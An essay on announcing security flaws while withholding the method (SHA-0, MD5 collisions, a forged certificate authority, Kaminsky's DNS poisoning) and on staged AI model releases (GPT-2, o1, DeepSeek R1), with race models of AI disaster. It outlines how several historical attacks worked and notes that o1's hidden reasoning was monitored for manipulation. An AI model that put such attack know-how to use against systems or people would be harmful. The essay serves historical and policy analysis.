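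Matthew Green reported in *Attack of the week* (2015) that 36.7 percent of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates would supply an export-grade RSA key. He had first put the figure at 5.2 percent. The table shows the share of servers at risk. The FREAK figures come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, based on daily scans of the internet, and the Logjam figures come from Adrian and colleagues.

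| Servers with secure connections | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, later scan | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with certificates browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Those among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |

The large fall in the first row probably reflects quick repairs by a few companies, because most of the affected sites belonged to content distribution networks, which deliver web pages for many customers. The owners of popular sites each had to make their own repairs, and the percentage for those sites hardly changed. All these percentages are for servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many attacks took place.

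Adrian and colleagues say that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. But researchers publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, five months before the export limits ended. Server owners therefore had more than fifteen years' notice that these keys were unsafe. Switching them off would have taken very little effort, but few people had a reason to check for a feature that no modern browser was supposed to use.

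## Flaws announced without the method, 1994 to 2008

The researchers who factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999 published the factors, so anyone could check the result. But in four cases between 1994 and 2008, people who found flaws announced them and withheld the method, at least for a while. Outsiders took about three years to find an attack in one of these cases and 13 days in another.

### The one-bit correction to SHA

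In May 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Standard, a hash function designed by the NSA and now usually called SHA-0. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in it, but did not describe the flaw. NIST said the function was less secure than the researchers had thought but still extremely reliable, and that products could keep using it until a correction took effect.

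It did publish the correction. By 21 June, Schneier had pointed out on a mailing list, in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), that it added exactly one line of assembly language. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the same formula in July. The corrected function, SHA-1, took effect on 2 October 1995 (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, 1995), 17 months after the announcement.

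Both versions cut a message into blocks of sixteen 32-bit words and stretch each block to 80 words, one for each step of the calculation. In SHA-0, each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones:

W(*t*) = W(*t* − 3) ⊕ W(*t* − 8) ⊕ W(*t* − 14) ⊕ W(*t* − 16).

The only change in SHA-1 is that it then rotates the result left by one place, with the leftmost bit moving to the right-hand end.

The added rotation was a strong hint about the flaw. XOR treats each bit position separately, so in SHA-0 each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. The stretching rule is therefore 32 copies of a small rule that turns 16 bits into 80, and a computer can try all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs almost instantly. The rotation mixes the positions, which makes this search impossible. Anyone comparing the two formulas could guess that the NSA's attack followed changes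 in a single bit position through the stretched message.

In 1998, Chabaud and Joux published an attack of this kind in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. They were looking for a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-0's hashes have 160 bits, and someone who hashes random messages can expect a collision after only about 2⁸⁰ tries, because every new hash can match any of the earlier ones.

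Chabaud and Joux did better by flipping one bit of one word and then flipping chosen bits in the next five words to cancel the effect. After six steps, the calculations for the two messages agree again. The stretching rule makes it impossible to change only a few of the 80 words, so they needed a pattern of these disturbances that the rule could produce. Only 128 of the 65,536 candidates met their basic requirements. Each disturbance cancels only some of the time, but with a good pattern they expected a collision after about 2⁶¹ tries, roughly half a million times fewer than 2⁸⁰.

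The method failed on SHA-1 because a usable pattern would almost certainly need at least 100 disturbances, compared with 27 for SHA-0. Each disturbance cuts the chance of success by a factor of at least four, so a hundred would bring the work to around 2²⁰⁰, far more than a random search.

*Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*, by Wang, Yu and Yin, reports that Xiaoyun Wang had already found the same pattern by algebra in 1997. Rediscovery therefore took about three years for Wang and four for Chabaud and Joux. It is hard to tell how much the correction helped. Chabaud and Joux knew of a report that the NSA had an attack faster than random search, and they identified the stretching rule as the only difference between the versions. But the NSA kept its attack secret, so nobody outside could confirm that Chabaud and Joux had found the same one.

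By then, defenders had finished replacing SHA-0, at least on paper. The standard was less than a year old when NIST announced the flaw, and few products can have depended on it. Joux published the first SHA-0 collision in August 2004, using about 80,000 hours of processor time to find it.

The episode helped the NSA's reputation less than it might have. Schneier thought the agency had skipped its usual years of review by adapting an academic design, Ronald Rivest's MD4. As with the tables in DES, outsiders later found that an unexplained choice had made the design stronger. But in 2005 Wang and her colleagues reduced the work of finding a SHA-0 collision to 2³⁹ operations and used the same techniques against SHA-1.

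### MD5 and the examples that gave away the method

MD5, which Rivest designed in 1991, was in much wider use. Its hashes have 128 bits, so a random search should need about 2⁶⁴ tries to find a collision. An attacker can use a collision to commit fraud by getting someone to sign a harmless document and then moving the signature to a harmful one with the same hash. The attacker has to prepare both documents together, so a collision does not let them match a document that somebody else has already written.

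Wang announced collisions in MD5 and several other hash functions in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2004. *A Study of the MD5 Attacks*, by Black, Cochran and Highland, reports that the talk included example collisions, the exact differences between the colliding messages, and estimates of the running time, but only a brief overview of the method.

The first examples from Wang's team collided under a slightly different function, not MD5 itself. Rescorla (2004), in *A collision in MD5'*, found on 16 August that some of the numbers were in the wrong byte order, and Steve Burnett of the company Voltage Security noticed that the calculation started from the wrong internal values. According to the computer security blog Freedom to Tinker, the attack would very likely extend to the real MD5. Wang's team posted corrected examples within two days.

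The mistake probably made the announcement more convincing, because a team that had found one pair by luck could not have produced new ones for a different starting point so quickly. Outsiders had in effect set the team a new problem, and by solving it the team showed that its method was real without revealing it.

Each message in the examples consisted of two blocks of sixteen words, and the two messages in a pair differed in only three words of each block, always by the same amounts. Anyone could run MD5 on both messages and subtract one set of internal values from the other after each of its 64 steps, which showed exactly where the differences appeared and where they canceled. In the pairs from Wang's team, the differences disappeared near the end of the second of MD5's four rounds, and a difference in a single bit then ran through most of the last two.

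This is the kind of path an attacker follows in differential cryptanalysis, and here readers could copy it from the answer. They could then work out which internal bits had to be 0 or 1 for the differences to follow the path. The first block had 290 such conditions and the second had 310. Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Greg Rose published an analysis of these conditions in October 2004.

The examples did not show how the team had chosen the path or how it met so many conditions quickly. In *MD5 collisions?*, Rose (2004) initially suggested that anyone could eventually get collisions by trying random pairs with the published differences. He soon called this too simple, because an efficient search has to solve the two blocks separately.

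On 8 March 2005, less than seven months after the talk, the Czech cryptographer Klima announced a method that found an MD5 collision in eight hours on an ordinary notebook computer (*Finding MD5 Collisions*, 2005). His program found the first block 1,000 to 2,000 times faster than Wang's team had, but the second 2 to 80 times slower. He concluded that the two methods probably differed in both parts, so he had apparently invented some of his technique rather than only recovering theirs. Wang and Hongbo Yu released drafts describing their method at about the same time, as Financial Cryptography noted in *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005).

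Even those papers left out important steps. Black and colleagues complained in 2006 that one crucial technique appeared almost entirely as a table, and that nobody had explained where the path came from. They reconstructed the technique and released a program that found collisions in an average of 11 minutes on a PC, compared with about an hour on an IBM supercomputer for Wang's team.

Attackers could do harm without the method. In December 2004 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, in *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, built an attack from the published examples alone. MD5 reads a file one block at a time, so once two files reach the same internal state, adding the same data to both keeps their hashes equal. Kaminsky added the same encrypted program to the two example messages, only one of which could unlock it, producing a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash.

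Defenders did much less with the news. NIST (2004) responded within days of the conference, mainly to reassure people about SHA-1. Researchers announced a weakness in SHA-1 the following year. Many organizations kept using MD5 because a pair of strange-looking messages seemed far from a forged signature on anything valuable.

### A forged certificate authority

A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to its public key. A company called a certificate authority checks who owns the site and signs a hash of the file. Browsers have a built-in list of authorities and accept any certificate whose signature leads back to one of them. Some authorities were still signing MD5 hashes in 2008.

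In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how to start from any two different texts and calculate endings that give both the same MD5 hash. In theory, an attacker could use this to obtain a signature on one certificate and move it to another. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues explain in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA* why few people worried. The certificate authority chooses a certificate's serial number and period of validity, and the attacker would have to predict both a day in advance. The attack also needed 8,192-bit public keys, but authorities often accepted no more than 2,048 bits. Some authorities thought these obstacles made the attack impractical, and others did not know about the danger.

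The team found that one authority, RapidSSL, was predictable enough to make it worth shortening the endings to fit into a 2,048-bit key. With the older method, this would have taken about 50 days on the team's cluster of 215 PlayStation 3 consoles, and a faster variant would have needed more than a petabyte of storage. The improved method took less than a day on average.

The team then bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL. It had the same MD5 hash as a second certificate, which RapidSSL had never seen and which made its owner a certificate authority. The team copied RapidSSL's signature from the first certificate to the second and could then impersonate any website to any common browser.

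Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in Berlin on 30 December 2008 that they had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate (*MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). They disclosed the target, the general approach and the hardware, but withheld the critical details of their collision method. They dated the certificate so that browsers would accept it only if the user set the clock back to August 2004, and they kept its private key under tight control. They published the method 71 days later, on 11 March 2009. Nobody is known to have reconstructed it before then.

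Finney (2008), in a summary for a cryptography mailing list, noted that the team had found six authorities still using MD5. Of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected, about 9,000 used MD5, and RapidSSL had issued 97 percent of those. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates on the day of the talk. Two other affected companies, TC TrustCenter and RSA, had responded publicly by 2 January.

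Four years of published collisions had not persuaded these companies, but a working forgery persuaded the largest of them in hours. Stevens and colleagues say they built it to give the authorities a strong reason to act and enough time to do so. The demonstration was easy to believe because anyone could check the signature on the forged certificate without knowing how the team had made it.

But this was an unusually easy migration. One company issued nearly all the vulnerable certificates, and it only had to change how it signed new ones. Its customers could keep their existing certificates, since the attack worked only when an authority signed a file that the attacker had prepared. Organizations with less obvious uses of MD5 were slower to replace it. Microsoft was one of them, and the makers of the Flame malware exploited a certificate system it had neglected.

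When investigators found Flame in 2012, Stevens examined its forged certificate and worked out that the attackers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack, so they had done their own cryptanalysis. That single certificate revealed part of their method, much as Wang's examples had revealed part of hers.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

Early in 2008 Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. He used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can repair a flaw and tells the public after an agreed delay. This was already common for software. Since 2000, the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, had normally given them 45 days before it published. Kaminsky's case was much larger than usual because many competing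 companies had to repair the same flaw at once.

An internet provider usually runs a server, called a resolver, that looks up addresses for its customers and remembers the answers for a while. Each query it sends carries a random 16-bit number, and it accepts only an answer with the same number. An attacker can send forged answers with guessed numbers and hope that one with the right number arrives before the real answer. Engineers had known of this attack for years but thought it slow, because after a failed attempt the resolver would remember the true address, perhaps for a day, before looking it up again.

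Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver had no stored answer for these names, so each question gave him another chance. His forged answer also included a false address for example.com's own servers, so one success could redirect everyone who used that resolver to reach the site. If an attacker can deliver 100 forged answers before each real one, guessing the right number out of 65,536 would take about 655 questions on average, which a computer can send in seconds.

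In March, engineers from the main DNS software makers met at Microsoft to agree on a fix. They released it together on 8 July. Kaminsky named the system and the danger but withheld the method, which he planned to present at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the method until then.

Some experts suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating an old problem. One of them, Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano, publicly vouched for the finding after Kaminsky explained the flaw to him privately. Ptacek's support made Kaminsky more credible, but telling him also increased the number of people who could leak the method.

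The repair made resolvers send each query from a randomly chosen port, a second number of up to 16 bits that an attacker would also have to guess. Anyone who read about it could see that the attack involved forging answers, but they still had to work out how an attacker could try again without waiting. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German security researcher who writes as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was essentially correct, though he was not a DNS specialist. He argued that the request for silence gave nobody extra time, since capable attackers could work out the flaw just as he had. Matasano had already prepared a full explanation to publish when the secret came out, and posted it within hours. The company soon removed it, but copies were already circulating.

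The secret had lasted 13 of the planned 29 days. Two days later, anyone could download working attack code for Metasploit, a popular security testing tool. H. D. Moore had helped write the code. On 29 July, a poisoned AT&T server in Texas sent people looking for Google, including some who worked at Moore's company, to a page of advertisements.

Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their own resolver. Between 8 and 13 July, 86 percent of the resolvers tested were vulnerable. By about 24 July the figure was 52 percent. The 13 days clearly protected many people, but those who visit such a page are probably more careful than average. At about the same time, Austria's computer emergency team found that roughly two-thirds of the country's resolvers were still unpatched. In August the Russian physicist Evgeniy Polyakov got past the repair itself in about ten hours, using two computers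 with a very fast connection to the target.

### Measured effects of disclosure

Economists have used data on hundreds of ordinary software flaws to study what happens after disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used records from honeypots, computers that researchers connect to the internet to see who attacks them. Attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined when a software maker patched a flaw that had been secret, but fell when it patched one that was already public.

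The likely explanation is that a patch shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old program with the new one to see which lines the maker changed. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues automated this step for five Microsoft programs and produced working attacks from the patches within minutes. The correction to SHA and the DNS repair gave similar clues, although neither directly revealed the attack.

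Disclosure also pressures software makers to release patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a company that published reports of flaws. They estimated that, at any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Makers responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies.

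*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) uses alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that the finder published immediately with flaws that the finder first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and to a slightly larger share of clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. In a 2015 paper, the same researchers found no effect on the total. Earlier attacks are still worse for defenders, because fewer of them have installed the repair.

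All these figures come from attacks that somebody noticed. Honeypots mostly attract people who attack at random, and alarm systems detect attacks that their makers already know about, so both can miss a careful spy with a secret method. People who find flaws also choose which ones to publish at once, perhaps because a software maker ignored their warnings, and those flaws may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers compared secrecy, patches and full disclosure, but did not directly test announcement without release. Users could usually repair the programs studied by installing an update, which is far easier than replacing a cipher.

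### What shortened rediscovery

| Case | What outsiders could use | Rediscovery time | What defenders had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-0, 1994 | Exact repair | About 3 years | Replaced the standard |
| MD5, 2004 | Examples and their differences | Under 7 months | Mostly kept using MD5 |
| Forged certificate, 2008 | The certificate and an earlier, slower method | None known in 71 days | Largest issuer had switched on day 1 |
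| DNS, 2008 | Repair and a description of the danger | 13 days | About half of those tested were safe |

The difficulty of the remaining problem probably mattered more than a named target or a visible repair. Every announcement named its target, and outsiders could see a repair for both SHA-0 and DNS, so neither factor alone can explain the differences between these cases. A reader could recover Kaminsky's method by combining facts about DNS that engineers already knew. Chabaud and Joux had to develop a new kind of attack on hash functions to break SHA-0, and they had little practical reason to hurry once SHA-1 had replaced it.

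The number of people able to work out each flaw also differed greatly. Few people outside government worked on hash functions in 1994, while thousands of engineers had to install the DNS repair and could wonder what it was for. Kaminsky had also told them when he would reveal the answer, which made finding it first a contest. Wang's announcement reached fewer specialists, but its examples let them check each guess against a known solution, which may be why they needed only months for a problem that was mathematically much harder than the DNS flaw.

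The table gives times only for people who published what they found. Kaminsky's request could restrain only researchers who wanted to cooperate, and an attacker who solved the puzzle in the first week would have had good reason to stay quiet. Thirteen days is therefore an upper limit on how long the DNS flaw stayed secret. Three years is likewise an upper limit for SHA-0, since other countries' intelligence agencies could study the same published formula.

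## Language models announced before release, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a weak version, withholding the strong one because it feared harm. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Kaminsky could ask other researchers to keep quiet for a month because the makers of DNS software already had a fix, but nobody had a fix for the harm OpenAI feared.

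### GPT-2 in four sizes

A language model predicts the next word of a text, and it can write by doing so repeatedly. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts to write on familiar topics, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

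OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and the smallest version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the implications of such models.

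In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while watching for misuse.

| Parameters | Share of full size | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 8% | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | 23% | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 50% | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 100% | November 2019 |

OpenAI weighed the risk of misuse against the chance that others would soon publish something similar. By May it thought many organizations could already train a model like the second version, so withholding that version would have done little to prevent misuse. It also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI considered both practices worth repeating.

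The partners' results were mixed. In a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By that measure, the version released in August was already nearly as convincing as the full model, so withholding the full model for about ten more weeks gave people little extra protection.

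Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from a machine, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people.

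When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was only somewhat reassuring, because people who flood a website with fake text try to avoid detection, and the partners had just shown that readers were bad at recognizing such text.

### The students' copy

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. This was about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its full model.

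In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 at cloud computing prices, and Google provided the computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington. OpenAI had said it chose web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, so the students collected such pages themselves. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text, and tried several times without success to reach its researchers for details.

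The students compared their model with OpenAI's by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The two models had similar perplexities on most of the test texts. That is good evidence that the students had reproduced the main result, but perplexity doesn't directly measure how convincing the writing is. The sample they published begins as an attack on recycling and ends by inviting the reader to join a recycling network.

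Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had earlier announced that he would release a copy of GPT-2, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He admitted in *Addendum* that he had let training and test data mix and that his model differed from OpenAI's because he lacked some of the details. OpenAI's request for restraint therefore worked with one student but not with two others, and a single release is enough to make a model public.

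The students had much more help than the cryptographers who rediscovered a secret attack. OpenAI had withheld the finished model but published the method, so the students needed computing power and patience more than insight. The NSA did the reverse with SHA-0 in 1994, publishing the repaired function but keeping the attack secret.

### The dispute over the delay

Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's decision. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work hard to reproduce. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, at first argued that such models weren't dangerous. He later published his team's model in full and argued that the dangers were a reason for openness, because researchers needed access to study defences.

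*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) appeared the next day on the website of fast.ai, a teaching organization. It made the case for release because that side had received less careful thought, but it did not claim to know the answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that researchers had to get used to considering misuse before they published.

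OpenAI had already responded in its announcement. It was not sure the decision was right, but it expected AI researchers to need rules for publication eventually and wanted to start testing one. Practising while mistakes do little harm has some value. But a false alarm damages credibility, and a rehearsal is weak evidence of how researchers will behave when more is at stake. The NSA's review of papers in the 1980s also left it unclear how researchers would behave in a more serious case.

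The charge of publicity-seeking is hard to settle. OpenAI set up a company to attract investors a month after the announcement, so it had a reason to want attention whether or not its fears were sincere. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024 and warned about using imagined future risks to justify policies in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He still supported the announcement's proposal that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

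For a while, others followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that the company Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and that Grover's makers also held back their large versions. Grover's makers published those versions some months later. OpenAI itself moved towards keeping its models private. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, over the internet without publishing the weights.

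Staged release has remained a common recommendation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. If the company chooses, testers may fear losing access when they report something unflattering. Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online in 2022 before releasing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

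### Whether publication helps defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute took arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that those arguments depend on facts about software that often don't hold for AI.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It adds little for attackers who would have found the knowledge themselves or who can't use it. It most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Which attackers are in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps the most capable attackers, who can write their own code. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't pay to train a model.

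Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and people can put it in place. Software often meets both conditions, because its maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

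Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like locks than software, because it exploits social habits. People recognize each other by voice, for example, and criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. No update can stop people from relying on voices in this way.

A detector for synthetic voices or text might help, but attackers can adapt to it. Grover's makers filtered its articles through their detector and found that the remaining ones were harder to catch. A voice detector would also have to listen to people's calls. The defenders who could do most, such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers who could probably have worked out the same things without published research. The two authors tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it prevents it, and that this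 happens more often than when software flaws are published.

Their argument is careful, but they compare typical cases without measuring any of them. GPT-2 fits their description of a harm without a patch, but nobody found strong evidence of misuse in its first nine months. They also acknowledge that security is the only benefit of open research they consider.

Another weakness is the paper's treatment of research that someone else would soon publish anyway. It advises a laboratory to disregard that likelihood and ask what it would want the whole field to do. That makes sense if the field can agree on a rule. If it can't, a laboratory that follows the advice only delays publication until another group publishes, as OpenAI found in August 2019.

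The argument is also weaker for models that threaten computer security rather than social habits. Software makers can usually patch the flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

### Keeping a model and keeping a mathematical result

Ciphers fall between software and locks, since people can replace a broken one, but only slowly. People cannot install a fix for a flood of convincing fake text, so delaying a release gives them time to adapt their habits, but there is no date after which they will be safe. The nearest equivalent in cryptography is the harm from messages an adversary has already recorded.

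A mathematical attack is much easier to leak than a model. Someone can write it on paper or explain it in conversation, and a listener who gets only a hint may work out the rest, as Dullien did with the DNS flaw. GPT-2's weights would take up about six gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and nobody can deduce them from an announcement. A rival has to steal the file or train another model that works about as well.

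The need for data and computing protects a language model from being copied only while computing stays expensive. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, describes a program that trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. The full model has 12 times as many parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would have cost about $250, compared with the $50,000 that students spent five years earlier. A company can roughly forecast when its model will be cheap to copy, but the discoverer of a secret cryptographic attack cannot forecast when someone else will find it. For example, a bright student could have discovered differential cryptanalysis at any time during the years IBM kept it secret.

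A model's owner can also let people use the model without giving them a copy, monitor what they do and cut off those who misuse it. Someone who discovers a cryptographic attack could in principle offer a similar service, breaking keys on request, but few people would have a legitimate reason to use it.

These advantages apply to the weights but not to the method for making a model, which is about as hard to contain as any other idea.

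### o1 and DeepSeek's answer

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the model but withheld most of the method. It disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The training improved the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

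The results showed that the approach was worth copying. With one attempt per problem on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent and o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI also published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and more computing time per answer.

OpenAI published a few of o1's chains of thought as examples but otherwise showed users only summaries. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that developers had to pay for text they couldn't see. OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and did not want to show users reasoning it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited competitive advantage. The newsletter writer Ramirez-Camara took that reason as a sign that the approach was promising. Bostrom expected people to react this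 way to a visible attempt to hide an idea.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and an account of its training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple method. DeepSeek took an existing language model, V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

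advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

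DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, generating about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, slightly above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1. This training included no human examples of reasoning. The model's chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added some readable examples and further rounds of training for the finished R1.

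### How much the announcement helped

The students took six months to reproduce GPT-2 from a published method. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, although OpenAI had withheld most of the method. OpenAI's announcement must have helped somewhat, because a laboratory unsure whether large-scale reinforcement learning was worth its cost now knew that it had been at least once, and roughly how the benefit grew with computing power.

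But DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build R1. Its researchers had published the reinforcement learning method GRPO in early 2024, months before o1, and V3-Base was a strong model to start from. The goal was not secret either. According to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with reinforcement learning. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a method similar to R1's in the same month that R1 came out.

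Ten weeks is also very little time to build a working preview from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably begun before September. The announcement may mainly have persuaded it to work faster or spend more, and nobody outside the company can say how many months this saved.

Copying is another possible explanation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek later denied copying o1's reasoning. Hiding the chains of thought would have made such copying harder, because a rival could collect o1's answers and summaries but not the reasoning behind them. But hiding them could not stop DeepSeek from training a model to develop its own reasoning by trial and error, a method that is now standard and that anyone with enough computing power can use.

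### When rivals know each other's strength

Competitors also learn from an announcement how far ahead the announcer is, and this may change how carefully they work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which such knowledge can make a disaster more likely.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its best safety level given what the others choose.

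The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. With a high *µ*, skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

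Suppose enmity is 1 and both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can set its safety level as high as 0.3, because the other team could only draw level by dropping all its precautions. That would make disaster certain, which is no better for that team than losing. If the leader were any more careful, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. A leader with a small known lead therefore has to take large risks. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too.

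An honest announcement moves the teams towards the last column, which makes a disaster more likely in the first two rows, no more or less likely in the third, and less likely in the fourth. The warning about too much information therefore applies most strongly when the teams are hostile or skill matters a lot.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team with a given lead in score wins with probability

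1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 50. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless leads are highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners, and the first effect is usually larger. They also point to the American atomic bomb project, which hurried partly because nobody knew how little progress Germany had made.

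*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how a country behaves when it trails a rival in a risky technology. If the rivalry is moderate or the trailing country isn't very capable, it uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. An announcement that gives away part of the method might therefore matter more than one that only reveals a lead, because it helps the trailing country catch up.

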